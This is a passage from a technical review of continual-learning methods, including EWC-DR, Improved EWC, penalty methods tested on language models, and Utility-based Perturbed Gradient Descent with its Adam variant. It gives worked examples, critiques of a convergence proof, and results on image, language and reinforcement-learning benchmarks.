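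| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang change the sign of every logit before computing importance. The network's predictions and training stay the same. The reversed probabilities are

p̃ₖ = exp(−zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼ)

and a sample adds (yₖ − p̃ₖ)²hⱼ² to the importance. A confident correct prediction has a high logit for the correct class, so its reversed probability is close to 0 and the squared difference is close to 1. Well-fitted samples now count most, while samples that the model gets badly wrong count for little. This seems reasonable for a method that preserves existing abilities, since the model has little to lose on a sample it already gets wrong.

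Liu and Chang also criticise MAS, which in its usual form gives the weights for class k an importance proportional to the absolute value of zₖ. MAS therefore strongly protects the weights for a class with a very negative logit, although the class's probability is close to zero and would stay there if the logit changed somewhat. They call this redundant protection.

According to Liu and Chang, logit reversal avoids redundant protection because the wrong classes contribute very little. But the reversed probabilities sum to 1, so each wrong class contributes little only if the probability is spread over many of them. If the logits are 5, 0 and −5 and the first class is correct, the third class has a reversed probability of 0.993. Its weights then receive almost as much protection as those for the correct class, which is the fault Liu and Chang found in MAS. With two classes, both always receive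 equal protection.

Liu and Chang tested the method, EWC-DR, on three image collections with 100 or 200 classes. The network learned the classes in groups and kept no old images. At the end, it had to classify images from all the classes, with no indication of which group each image came from. In one design, the first group contained 40 or more classes and the rest arrived in 5, 10 or 20 smaller groups. In the other, all groups were the same size. The table gives final accuracy for some of these settings, averaged over three runs.

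| Setting | EWC | MAS | Online EWC | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, large first group and 10 more | 5.8% | 13.7% | 16.1% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet subset, 20 equal groups | 5.3% | 11.5% | 6.3% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 equal groups | 5.5% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 equal groups | 5.3% | 7.4% | 11.0% | 12.1% |

Online EWC keeps a single running total of importance. EWC-DR did best in every setting, but its gains over EWC were smallest with 20 equal groups of classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet it beat online EWC by only about one point. Starting with a large group favours strong protection, because that group then makes up a large share of the final test.

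The comparison may also exaggerate the gain over ordinary EWC. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, which van de Ven identified as one of the libraries that square gradients only after combining them in batches. If their EWC baseline worked this way, it needed a much larger λ than usual.

They also trained a model that handles images and text on four tasks in turn. Average accuracy at the end was 52.6% with EWC-DR and 43.0% with EWC, and the model learned the newest task equally well with either method. Even with EWC-DR, accuracy on the first task, answering questions about pictures, fell from 67.7% to 33.6%.

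### Normalising by the size of the error

Wiest instead asks what the penalty should preserve. The empirical Fisher penalises changes in the loss on each old sample, while Wiest's Improved EWC (IEWC) penalises how far the network's output moves from the set of outputs that have the same loss, called a level set.

Let r be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, which for a classifier is the list of differences pₖ − yₖ. If the output changes by a small amount Δz, the loss changes by about r·Δz, the sum of the products of their entries. The distance from the level set is that change divided by the length of r. IEWC therefore divides each sample's squared gradient by the squared length of r:

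Importance of weight i = average of gᵢ² / (‖r‖² + τ)

The damping term τ prevents division by zero. In the main tests it was 1% of the median ‖r‖², so a sample still loses most of its influence if its error is far below typical. A sample with no error contributes nothing.

For squared error with one output, dividing each sample's squared gradient by ‖r‖² without damping gives exactly the Fisher diagonal. In the two-sample example from the fifth section, the empirical Fisher, (0.045, 0.5), ranked the two weights in the opposite order from the Fisher diagonal, (4.5, 0.5). With damping, IEWC gives about (3.0, 0.5), which restores the correct order.

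Normalisation also limits the influence of mislabelled samples. In Wiest's small networks with 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped samples' share of total importance fell from 78% to 5.4%. Normalisation also reduced the accuracy lost to flipped labels on CIFAR-100. When a quarter of the training labels were flipped, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 27.7% with EWC, from 59.3% to 46.0% with EWC-DR, and from 59.8% to 53.2% with IEWC.

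The most careful test used ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. A pretrained image model learned the 200 classes in ten tasks of 20, with training limited to a small set of added weights. Wiest chose λ from five values using separate validation images, then ran each method on the same ten orderings of the classes.

| Method | Final accuracy |
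|---|---|
| No penalty | 28.1% |
| MAS | 46.0% |
| EWC, observed labels | 64.2% |
| EWC, labels drawn from the model | 64.8% |
| IEWC | 66.2% |
| Training on all tasks together | 82.0% |

IEWC beat EWC with observed labels by 2.00 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07. Wiest had decided in advance that a difference of one point would matter in practice, and the lower end of the interval is just below that. A stronger penalty might also have changed the gap, because both methods did best on the validation images with the largest λ tested. The repair is a small refinement compared with adding ordinary EWC, which made a difference of 36 points.

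In Wiest's broader study, IEWC's gains over EWC varied by task. IEWC scored 0.47 out of 1 at labelling the pixels of photographs, compared with EWC's 0.09, but it was slightly worse at forecasting and about equal for the image generator. On ImageNet-R, EWC-DR scored 56.9%, below EWC's 59.8%, so its large advantage in Liu and Chang's tests doesn't hold everywhere. Wiest chose the broader study's settings using the same scores the study reports, so its results are less reliable than those of the main ImageNet-R test.

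### Penalties in language models

Wiest's repair made no difference in a language model. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, learned three tasks in all six orders, with training again limited to a small set of added weights. Final scores averaged 57.0% without a penalty, 57.0% with EWC and 56.9% with IEWC. Training on all the tasks together gave 63.9%, so there was room for improvement.

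Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 100 sets of questions and answers in turn, then tested it on all 100. One dataset paired random strings of symbols, another contained facts about invented entities, and the third contained real questions the model couldn't answer beforehand.

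They combined penalties with three other mechanisms. Replay trained the model on text that its previous version had generated. Distillation kept its predictions on the new task's text close to those of the previous version. Merging added the LoRA weights to the model's weights after each task, and the next task began with new LoRA weights. The table shows the share of all answers that the model still gave correctly at the end, averaged over three runs.

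| Method | Random symbols | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| SI | 1.3% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Online EWC | 1.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Replay | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Replay and merging | 16.6% | 32.4% | 48.2% |
| SI, replay and merging | 15.7% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| All four, with SI as the penalty | 18.5% | 41.8% | 44.3% |

On their own, the penalties preserved almost nothing. Online EWC also hindered new learning. Just after training on the random-symbol questions, the model answered only 86% of them correctly, compared with 97% without protection. These results may partly reflect the settings. Zhang and colleagues tried only one strength for each penalty, and they computed EWC's importances from observed labels after the model had memorised nearly all the answers. Well-fitted samples should lose most of their protection under these conditions.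 They did not test EWC-DR or IEWC.

SI was more useful in combination with other mechanisms. Averaged over all combinations of them, adding SI raised retention by 5.8 points on the invented facts and 6.3 on the real questions, but had no detectable effect on the random symbols. Replay added 9.5 to 19.3 points, and merging added 5.9 to 20.5.

It is unclear why SI helps when combined with merging. Merging replaces the LoRA weights after each task, but SI applies its old importance scores and reference values to the new weights in the same positions, so the scores no longer describe the weights they protect. This mismatch should make SI less effective with merging than without it. It was significantly less effective on the random symbols, but not on the other two datasets. Some of SI's benefit may therefore come from restraining the weights in general rather than from identifying the important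 ones.

None of the combinations preserved the model's general abilities. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After 100 tasks with SI, replay and merging, it averaged 13.0% when the tasks were invented facts and 13.4% when they were real questions. SI began measuring importance only with the first of the 100 tasks, so it had no importances from the original training, and any protection its penalty gave to the weights behind those abilities was incidental.

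## Scaling each weight's update by its utility

The penalties in the previous section measure how far each weight has moved from a saved value, so they need a signal for when to save that value. Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent (UPGD), the method for which Elsayed and Mahmood developed their utility estimates, saves no old values. It multiplies each weight's update by a factor between 0 and 1, called a gate, that shrinks as the weight's utility grows, so useful weights move more slowly. The method stores one extra number per weight and applies the same update rule to every sample, whether or not the task has changed.

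### The update rule

For each sample, the learner runs a forward and a backward pass, which give the gradient g for every weight w. It then takes six steps:

1. Estimate each weight's utility M on the sample, either first-order or, with HesScale, second-order.
2. Update the weight's utility trace: U ← βU + (1 − β)M.
3. Correct the trace for having started at zero: Û = U/(1 − βᵗ), where t is the number of samples so far.
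4. Find the largest corrected trace in the network, η, and divide every trace by it.
5. Apply the sigmoid to get the scaled utility: S = sigmoid(Û/η).
6. Update the weight: w ← w − α(g + ξ)(1 − S), where ξ is random noise and 1 − S is the gate.

The decay rate β sets how far back the trace extends. With β = 0.9999, it covers roughly the last 10,000 samples, and with β = 0.9 only about the last ten. Elsayed and Mahmood searched over settings and chose 0.9999 for the shuffled-digit stream but 0.9 for a stream of letters and digits whose labels change every 2,500 samples. At 0.9, the trace contains almost nothing from earlier tasks, so a weight stays protected only while it is useful for current samples.

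After one sample with β = 0.999, the raw trace is a thousandth of that sample's utility, and step 3 restores the full value. The correction is the same for every weight, so dividing by the largest trace in step 4 cancels it, and step 3 has no effect on the gates under this scaling.

Step 4 also makes the gates independent of the size of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles every trace, including the largest, and leaves the ratios unchanged. UPGD therefore has no penalty strength to tune, though it needs values for β and the amount of noise. The printed pseudo-code resets η at the start of each layer, so taken literally it would keep only the maximum of the last layer processed, but the text makes clear that η is the maximum over all the weights.

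A single extreme weight can give all the other weights nearly identical gates. In Llama-7B, removing the super weight raised the loss about 77 times as much as removing 7,000 other large weights together. If the traces reflected this, even a weight as useful as those 7,000 combined would have a ratio of 0.013 and a gate of 0.497, while a useless weight would have a gate of 0.5.

### One step with two weights

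Suppose the two-weight model is on its first sample, so the corrected traces equal the utilities. The correct answer is 3, the step size is 0.1, and there is no noise. The table uses true utility, which equals second-order utility in this model.

| | w₁ = 0.5 | w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.375 | 3.0 |
| Utility divided by the largest | 0.125 | 1 |
| Scaled utility | 0.531 | 0.731 |
| Gate | 0.469 | 0.269 |
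| Gradient | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Change with SGD | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Change with UPGD | 0.023 | 0.027 |

SGD moves w₂ twice as far as w₁, whereas UPGD moves them by nearly the same amount. The prediction rises from 2.5 to 2.58 with UPGD and to 2.75 with SGD, so the protection slows learning considerably on this sample. With first-order utilities of 0.25 and 1.0, the gate for w₁ would be slightly smaller (0.438) and the gate for w₂ would be the same.

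### How much protection the sigmoid allows

Elsayed and Mahmood write that a weight with a scaled utility of 1 is fully protected and stays unaltered, while a weight with a scaled utility of 0 gets the whole update. Their earlier summary of the method, a 2023 workshop poster, gives the same description and names the sigmoid as the scaling function. But the sigmoid reaches 0 and 1 only at minus and plus infinity, and dividing by the largest trace keeps the ratio at or below 1 whenever that trace is positive.

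| Trace divided by the largest | Scaled utility | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The most useful weight in the network therefore still moves 54% as fast as a useless one. Only weights with strongly negative traces get close to the full update. Giving these weights the largest updates is questionable if the traces are first-order, since Datta and colleagues found that language models can depend heavily on the weights with the lowest first-order scores.

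Slowing a weight down doesn't preserve it for long if the new data keep pushing it the same way. With a curvature of 1, a step size of 0.01 and a gate of 0.269, a weight moves 93% of the way to a new task's optimal value within 1,000 samples. EWC's penalty grows as the weight moves away from its old value, so the weight settles at a compromise between the tasks.

In the previous section's two-task example, the weights (0.5, 1) solve task A exactly, and the model then trains on task B until the loss there is zero. Suppose the gates stay at 0.484 and 0.269, the values set by task A's utilities, though in practice they would change during task B. Training ends at about (1.46, 1.54), with a loss of 2.07 on task A. That loss was 2.53 without any protection and 0.50 with EWC, which also left a loss of 0.22 on task B. Freezing w₂ completely would have given a task A loss of 1.13. The gates therefore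 reduce the damage here, but by much less than a reader would expect from the description of full protection.

A scaling function that reached 1 would completely block a weight's update. If the scaled utility were the ratio itself, with negative values set to zero, the weight with the largest trace could not move until another weight's trace became larger. At the start of training, this would hold one weight at an essentially random value.

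The sigmoid also halves the step for every weight with a utility of zero, so UPGD at a given step size is closer to SGD at half that step size. A search over step sizes in factors of ten, like Elsayed and Mahmood's, can't fully compensate for this. Doubling UPGD's step size would remove the discrepancy. The published formulas don't include this doubling, so when reproducing the results, it's worth checking whether the released code does.

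### Noise, weight decay and related rules

The noise is for weights that gradients can no longer change. If a ReLU unit is inactive on every sample, the gradients and estimated utilities of its incoming weights are all zero. SGD leaves such a unit inactive indefinitely, but UPGD gives its weights a gate of 0.5 and keeps changing them at random. This may eventually reactivate the unit, so that gradients can train it again.

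The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For the shuffled-digit stream, Elsayed and Mahmood used a search to choose σ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01. The noise then moves a weight with a gate of 0.5 by about 0.0005 per sample. Because the moves are in random directions, they add up to only about 0.035 over a task of 5,000 samples. On two streams where the labels change but the images don't, they used a search to choose σ = 0.001. This makes sense, since the hidden units remain useful there and random changes to them would mostly do harm.

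The same mechanism can damage a weight that is useful only occasionally. While the weight's input is zero, its gradient and utility are also zero. With β = 0.999, its utility trace falls to less than 1% of its old value within 5,000 samples, and its gate returns to 0.5. The noise can still change the weight during this time.

Several related rules differ only in where they apply the gate and whether they shrink the weights. In the table, ρ = 1 − λα, where λ sets the strength of the weight decay.

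| Method | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| SGD with weight decay | ρw − αg |
| Perturbed gradient descent | w − α(g + ξ) |
| Shrink and Perturb | ρw − α(g + ξ) |
| Non-protecting UPGD | w − α(g + ξ(1 − S)) |
| UPGD | w − α(g + ξ)(1 − S) |
| UPGD-W | ρw − α(g + ξ)(1 − S) |

Setting every scaled utility to zero turns UPGD into perturbed gradient descent, an established method that adds the same amount of noise to every weight's gradient. In practice, the sigmoid keeps every scaled utility above zero. If all the other traces were negligible compared with the largest, nearly every weight would follow perturbed gradient descent at half the step size.

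Non-protecting UPGD adds noise mainly to the less useful weights but leaves the gradient at full strength, so it can help with loss of plasticity but not with forgetting. Elsayed and Mahmood included it to test whether gating the gradient matters. Their 2023 preprint also has a variant that drops the gradient and uses only noise. It also considers perturbed gradient descent with anti-correlated noise, in which successive perturbations tend to cancel.

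UPGD-W adds weight decay because small weights are easier to change. But the gate doesn't apply to the decay, so useful weights shrink as fast as useless ones. With the settings chosen for the shuffled-digit stream, λ = 0.01 and α = 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient loses 39% of its value over a 5,000-sample task. That suits a stream where old features become irrelevant. For the stream of letters and digits with changing labels, the best setting in the search was no weight decay.

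### When every utility is negative

Dividing by the largest trace assumes that it is positive. If every trace is negative, the largest is the one closest to zero, and every ratio is positive. The least harmful weight gets a ratio of 1, the others get ratios above 1, and the most harmful weight gets the smallest gate.

This happens in the two-weight model if the correct answer is −1, because the prediction of 2.5 is then so high that removing either weight would reduce the error. The table compares the usual global scaling with the local scaling described below, again for one step at α = 0.1.

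| Weight | Utility | Change with SGD | Gate, global | Change, global | Gate, local | Change, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −1.625 | −0.35 | 0.269 | −0.094 | 0.577 | −0.202 |
| w₂ | −5.0 | −0.7 | 0.044 | −0.031 | 0.721 | −0.505 |

With global scaling, w₂ is barely updated even though it does most of the damage. First-order traces can cause the same reversal even when no weight is harmful. If the answers 3 and 2 are equally common, the two weights' first-order utilities always have the same sign, so both traces are negative about half the time. The gate for w₂ then switches between 0.27 and 0.02, although its true utility averages 2.0. The smaller gate happens to protect the more useful weight here.

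In a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, the maximum trace will almost always be positive. It can't be negative if any weight's input has always been zero, as with a weight attached to a blank corner pixel, because that weight's trace is exactly zero. An implementation still needs to guard against a negative maximum and against a maximum of zero, which would make the rule divide by zero.

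### Scaling within a unit or across units

Local scaling divides each trace by the square root of the sum of the squared traces for all the weights leading into the same unit. This divisor is never negative, so harmful weights always get gates above 0.5. For the original example with the answer 3, the divisor is 3.02, and the gates are 0.469 and 0.270, almost the same as before.

The two methods differ more in large layers. Suppose a unit has 784 inputs and all its incoming weights are equally useful. Local scaling then divides each trace by a length 28 times as large, so every weight has a ratio of 0.036 and a gate of 0.491, which barely protects it. Global scaling would give all of them a gate of 0.269 if they were the most useful in the network. Local scaling also ignores differences between units, so the most useful weight leading into an almost useless unit can get as much protection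 as the most useful weight leading into an essential one.

A feature-wise version of UPGD computes one trace for each hidden unit and gives all the weights leading into that unit the same gate. It updates the output layer by ordinary gradient descent. The feature-wise version needs far fewer traces, 450 instead of 281,700 for the digit network, but it can't protect one of a unit's incoming weights while leaving the others free to change.

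### The convergence result

Elsayed and Mahmood prove that UPGD approaches a point where the gradient of the average loss is small, as long as the problem stays the same. The loss may have many separate minima. The proof assumes that the gradient on each sample changes at a limited rate as the weights change, with K as the limit, and that the gradients and the noise have total variances of at most σ_g² and σₙ². It also assumes that every gate is at least some positive number r. The average expected squared length of the gradient over T steps is then at most

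2(f₁ − f\*) / [T(2αr − Kα²)] + Kα²(σₙ² + σ_g²/b) / (2αr − Kα²)

where f₁ is the initial average loss, f\* is its lowest possible value, and b is the batch size. The first term shrinks to zero as training continues, but the second doesn't depend on T. With a fixed step size and one sample at a time, UPGD is only guaranteed to reach a region where the gradient is small on average, as with SGD.

Elsayed and Mahmood state that full convergence requires a decreasing step size or an increasing batch size. By their formula, however, increasing the batch size is not enough on its own, because it reduces only the σ_g² part and not the added noise.

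The gates weaken the guarantee. With global scaling and at least one positive trace, r is 0.269. For small step sizes, this makes both terms of the bound about 3.7 times as large as without gates. The bound also requires the step size to be below 0.54/K instead of 2/K.

One step in the proof doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. It replaces the average of gate times gradient with the average gate times the average gradient, which is correct only if the gate and gradient are uncorrelated. But the proof sets the gate using each sample's own utility, which depends on the same gradient. In the two-weight model with the answers 3 and 2 equally common, the average loss is already at its minimum. The gate for w₁ is 0.469 when the answer is 3 and the gradient is −0.5, and 0.531 when the answer is 2 and the gradient is 0.5. The gated gradients average 0.016 instead of zero, so UPGD moves w₁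 away from the minimum. A long trace mostly removes this problem because a single sample has little influence on the gate, but the proof doesn't cover traces.

The proof also doesn't cover estimated utilities or ReLU networks, whose gradients can jump when a unit switches on or off. Most importantly, it assumes a fixed problem, so it shows that the gates and noise don't prevent learning but gives no guarantee about forgetting or plasticity when tasks change.

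### Using the gate with Adam

The gate works with SGD because a smaller gradient produces a smaller step. With Adam, the gate protects weights only if it is applied after the optimizer's normalisation, which cancels the overall scale of a weight's gradient. Multiplying the gradient by a constant multiplies m̂ and √v̂ by the same constant, so the step stays almost the same. On the first step of the two-weight example, gating before normalisation would let Adam, with its usual step size, move both weights by 0.001 whatever their gates were.

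When a gate changes over time, Adam cancels the effect of the change only gradually. Suppose the gradient is steady and a weight's gate falls from 0.5 to 0.269. Adam's step soon falls to 54% of its earlier size, because m̂ reflects only about the last ten gradients. But v̂ reflects about the last 1,000, and as it adjusts, the step recovers to 72% after 1,000 samples and 99% after 5,000, so the weight loses its protection even though its gate stays low.

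Elsayed and Mahmood's Adam-based version, Adaptive UPGD (AdaUPGD), avoids this by computing both averages from the original gradient and applying the gate afterwards:

w ← w − α(m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + ξ)(1 − S)

The first step in the example is then 0.00047 for w₁ and 0.00027 for w₂. The noise comes after the normalisation, so its size is relative to Adam's normalised step, not the raw gradient. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Elsayed and Mahmood used noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a thousandth of a typical full step.

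*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests what difference the order makes, though not with UPGD itself. A 256-million-parameter language model was trained on eight kinds of text in turn, including encyclopaedia articles, news and books. One of the methods tested multiplies each weight's gradient by a factor that falls as the weight's importance rises. This factor has the same form as UPGD's gate. The table shows forgetting, averaged over three runs, when importance comes from the Fisher diagonal. Forgetting is the average decline on earlier kinds of text from the model's best score to its final one.

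| Gradient used for m | Gradient used for v | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 12.6 |
| Reduced | Reduced | 10.9 |
| Reduced | Original | 9.7 |
| Original | Reduced | 11.8 |

Keeping the original gradient in v lowered forgetting by 1.2, and the improvement was the same with importances like those of synaptic intelligence. Using the reduced gradient in both of Adam's averages still lowered forgetting from 12.6 to 10.9, although it should give no protection when the factors are constant and the averages have settled. Perhaps it helped because v takes time to adjust after each change of text.

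Hu and colleagues examined this mechanism in projection methods, which shrink the part of the gradient that lies along directions important to earlier tasks. In theory, removing half of that part makes v smaller and so doubles the effective learning rate in those directions. They measured a factor of 2.14. They then varied only v and kept m fixed. Forgetting was 11.0 when they computed v from the reduced gradient, 9.1 when they used the original gradient, and 9.9 when they used a mixture of the two.

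The evidence that v matters is therefore fairly good, but v doesn't explain every result. Using the reduced gradient only in v should lengthen the steps of important weights and increase forgetting, yet in the table it lowered forgetting from 12.6 to 11.8. For projection, the paper reports both 12.1 and 13.4 for what appears to be the same arrangement. An improvement of 0.9 also remained under SGD with momentum, which has no v to distort.

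Preserving v can also increase forgetting. When Hu and colleagues chose texts whose gradients overlapped heavily with the protected directions, forgetting was 13.2 with plain Adam and 14.1 with fixed-strength projection that kept the original gradient in v. It fell to 9.4 when they also weakened the protection automatically as the overlap grew. A separate experiment suggests why. When 80% of the new text came from the old source, forgetting with plain Adam was 6.9, much lower than usual, presumably because the new text refreshed what the model already knew. Fixed protection blocked many of those useful updates, and forgetting was 12.2.

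AdaUPGD has no such adjustment. Its gate depends on how useful a weight is, not on whether the next update would help or harm old abilities. The gate makes the most useful weight's step 46% shorter than a useless weight's, which is close to the fixed 50% reduction that Hu and colleagues used.

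## Experiments with utility-scaled updates

In Elsayed and Mahmood's experiments, UPGD kept improving over hundreds of tasks on streams where most other methods stalled or declined, even though it still updates the most useful weight about half as fast as a useless one. Other groups later tested it on different kinds of tasks and got much weaker results.

### Four streams

The main experiments use four streams of a million images each, with one update per image. The datasets contain far fewer than a million images, so images reappear with a new arrangement of pixels or, usually, a new label. CIFAR-10, for example, has 60,000 images, so each one appears about 17 times.

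| Stream | What changes | Samples per task | Network | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Order of the pixels | 5,000 | Hidden layers of 300 and 150 units | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Labels | 2,500 | Two convolutional layers, then 120 and 84 units | 10 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | Labels | 2,500 | Hidden layers of 300 and 150 units | 20 |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs) | Labels | 2,500 | Small trainable network on top of a frozen ResNet-50 | 20 |

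In the digit stream, each new shuffle makes the old features irrelevant, so a decline in accuracy points to loss of plasticity rather than forgetting. In the other streams, only the class labels change, so a network can adapt by changing its last layer and keeping the rest. A learner that has to relearn its hidden layers each time is forgetting something useful.

Elsayed and Mahmood expected CIFAR-10 to involve only forgetting, and the other two label streams to involve loss of plasticity as well. They reasoned that CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a class has a 10% chance of keeping its label after a change, compared with about 2% for EMNIST's 47 classes and 1% for mini-ImageNet's 100. The measurements agreed with the prediction for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, but the explanation is doubtful. About 90% of the labels change on CIFAR-10 and 98% on EMNIST, a small difference, and the two streams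 also use different images and networks.

The mini-ImageNet stream is a narrow test of forgetting because only the small network on top of the ResNet-50 can forget. The ResNet-50's weights are fixed, and it was trained on ImageNet, which contains the mini-ImageNet photographs.

### Measuring forgetting and plasticity online

Most studies measure forgetting by returning to old tasks and testing the network on them. Elsayed and Mahmood use only the accuracy of the learner's predictions as it makes them. They divide the stream into windows two tasks long and define forgetting from one window to the next as

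Fₖ₊₁ = Aₖ − Aₖ₊₁

where Aₖ is the average accuracy in window k. Added up over T windows, everything in between cancels and the total is A₁ − A_T. A negative total means that the learner does better on recent tasks than it did at the start, presumably because it reuses what it has learned. This requires old features to remain relevant and all tasks to be equally hard.

The total measures how much accuracy improves rather than how high it is. A learner that rises from 30% to 60% scores −0.3, which counts as better than the 0 scored by a learner that stays at 65% throughout, although the second is always more accurate. The measure also doesn't show whether a network can still do an old task. This hardly matters on the label streams, because the old answers are now wrong.

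The plasticity of a learner on a sample Z is the share of the loss that its update removes:

p(Z) = max(0, 1 − L(W†, Z) / max(L(W, Z), ε))

W† is the set of weights after the update, and ε prevents division by zero. The value is 1 if the updated network matches the target exactly and 0 if the update doesn't help. Overall loss of plasticity is the average plasticity in the first window minus the average in the last, p̄₁ − p̄_T. The windows start halfway through the stream, so the measure misses any plasticity that a learner loses in the first 500,000 samples.

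In the two-weight model with the answer 3 and a step size of 0.1, SGD has a plasticity of 0.75 and UPGD has 0.29. With a step size of 0.2, SGD would reach the answer exactly and score 1. With 0.4, it would overshoot, leaving an error as large as the one it started with, and score 0. Plasticity therefore depends heavily on the step size, so changes over time within one method are easier to interpret than differences between methods.

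On the digit stream, average plasticity over the last 100 tasks correlated strongly with average accuracy. Elsayed and Mahmood conclude that accuracy is a fair indicator of plasticity when loss of plasticity is the only problem, but they don't expect this to hold where forgetting also affects accuracy.

### Penalty methods without task boundaries

The comparison includes SGD and Adam with weight decay, perturbed gradient descent, Shrink and Perturb, and non-protecting UPGD. Elsayed and Mahmood also adapted four penalty methods (EWC, synaptic intelligence, MAS and RWalk) to streaming. All four use the update

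w ← w − α[g + κΩ(w − w̄)]

where κ sets the strength of the penalty, Ω is the weight's importance, and w̄ is a running average of the weight's own past values. The running average replaces the copy of the weights that the original methods save at the end of each task. In streaming EWC, Ω is a running average of squared gradients, and in streaming MAS it is a running average of gradient magnitudes. The streaming version of synaptic intelligence divides a running average of each weight's contribution to lowering the loss by the square of its average movement.

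The anchor w̄ has to move slowly, or the weight would never be far from it. On EMNIST and mini-ImageNet, the best settings for streaming EWC gave w̄ a decay rate of 0.9999. If a weight jumps to a new value when the labels change, w̄ covers only 22% of the distance by the end of the new task, so the penalty still pulls the weight towards values from earlier tasks. On the digit stream, where earlier values are useless, the search selected a faster anchor and a penalty so weak that it had almost no effect.

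### Results on the four streams

On the digit stream, the methods designed only to prevent forgetting kept declining, as did Streaming RWalk, although the original method was meant to address both problems. Shrink and Perturb and UPGD-W, the version of UPGD with weight decay, did not decline. In most of the networks, a growing share of units output zero and fewer weights received any gradient. The exceptions were UPGD-W, its non-protecting version, and Shrink and Perturb, which all combine noise with weight decay.

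In a longer version of this test, with 15 million samples and a new shuffle every 60,000, UPGD-W kept learning new tasks quickly, while Adam learned them more and more slowly.

On CIFAR-10, every method improved over the stream, and most showed no loss of plasticity. Methods without protection against forgetting, such as Adam with weight decay, levelled off at slightly above 40% accuracy, while UPGD-W and the penalty methods kept improving.

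The methods differed more clearly on EMNIST. UPGD-W, streaming EWC and streaming MAS improved throughout and overtook the methods that address only plasticity. Streaming synaptic intelligence declined, and streaming RWalk, which had done well on CIFAR-10, performed poorly. Results were similar on mini-ImageNet, where streaming EWC was among the best methods and Shrink and Perturb held steady at a lower accuracy.

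UPGD-W was therefore the most consistent method, but not always the most accurate. It outperforms streaming EWC mainly on the digit stream, where preserving weights does not help. On the label streams, a penalty with a slowly moving anchor can do about as well, though it stores two extra numbers per weight while UPGD stores one.

### What each part of UPGD contributes

To find out which parts of UPGD-W matter, Elsayed and Mahmood added noise, weight decay and the gate to SGD, and removed them one at a time from the complete method. They ran each version ten times on all four streams.

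Noise and weight decay each improved on plain SGD, and the two together kept accuracy level. Weight decay mattered more than noise on the digit stream and on mini-ImageNet. Adding the gate made accuracy rise steadily, rather than stay level, on all three label streams, but helped only slightly on the digit stream.

The gate also worked without noise or weight decay. SGD with only the gate kept improving on the label streams, where adding noise and weight decay made no significant difference. On the digit stream, the gate alone stopped the decline, and adding noise and weight decay raised accuracy and plasticity further. The best setting for CIFAR-10 used no noise and very little weight decay.

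The experiments don't control for step size. The gate roughly halves the step for nearly every weight, but no ungated method was run with a step half as large. Running SGD with a constant gate of 0.5, or with UPGD's gates shuffled among the weights, would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right weights. Smaller steps alone can't easily explain the steady gains on the label streams, but they could well be part of why the gate stops the decline on the digits.

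### First- and second-order utility

All the results above use first-order utility. Elsayed and Mahmood compared it with second-order utility on two small regression problems. The network receives 16 random inputs and has to output the average of two of them, or the negative of that average. Its hidden layers have 300 and 150 units but no activation functions, so it can compute only weighted sums.

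In one problem, the relevant pair of inputs changes every 200 samples. In the other, the pair stays fixed but the sign of the answer flips every 200 samples, so the network could adapt by reversing its output weights. SGD got worse over time on both problems, even though the network is linear. On the first problem, the output weights had shrunk, which made it hard to change the weights in earlier layers.

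UPGD improved on both problems and outperformed perturbed gradient descent, Shrink and Perturb, and the non-protecting version. Second-order utility worked better than first-order, and running averages worked better than single-sample utilities. This is consistent with the ranking test on 300 weights but, like that test, doesn't show whether HesScale's extra computation would be worthwhile on the image streams.

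UPGD also did better than SGD on ordinary MNIST digits with no task changes, so the gates didn't slow learning overall in that test.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so the data keep changing even when the task stays the same. Elsayed and Mahmood trained simulated robots with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm, for much longer than usual. With Adam, performance rose and then fell, a problem known as policy collapse. With AdaUPGD, the Adam-based version of UPGD, performance kept rising. They ran each method 40 times in each environment.

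PPO's other settings were the defaults of a public implementation that uses Adam, which should favour Adam. However, AdaUPGD's utility trace needed some adjustment, with a decay rate of 0.999 in most environments but 0.9 in the two with humanoid robots. Like the ablations, the comparison also doesn't account for the effect of smaller steps, since AdaUPGD's gates shorten most of Adam's steps by about half. Without a run of Adam with smaller steps, or with noise alone, it isn't clear that protecting useful weights prevented the collapse.

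### Computation and tuning

Elsayed and Mahmood timed single updates on a network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, averaging over 10,000 updates. They used batches of 100 digits, which makes UPGD's overhead look smaller than it would be in streaming. First-order UPGD computes its traces, gates and noise once per update, whatever the batch size. The forward and backward passes take up most of the computation with 100 samples, but they need only a few multiplications per weight with one sample, so the gate can then account for a large share of the total.

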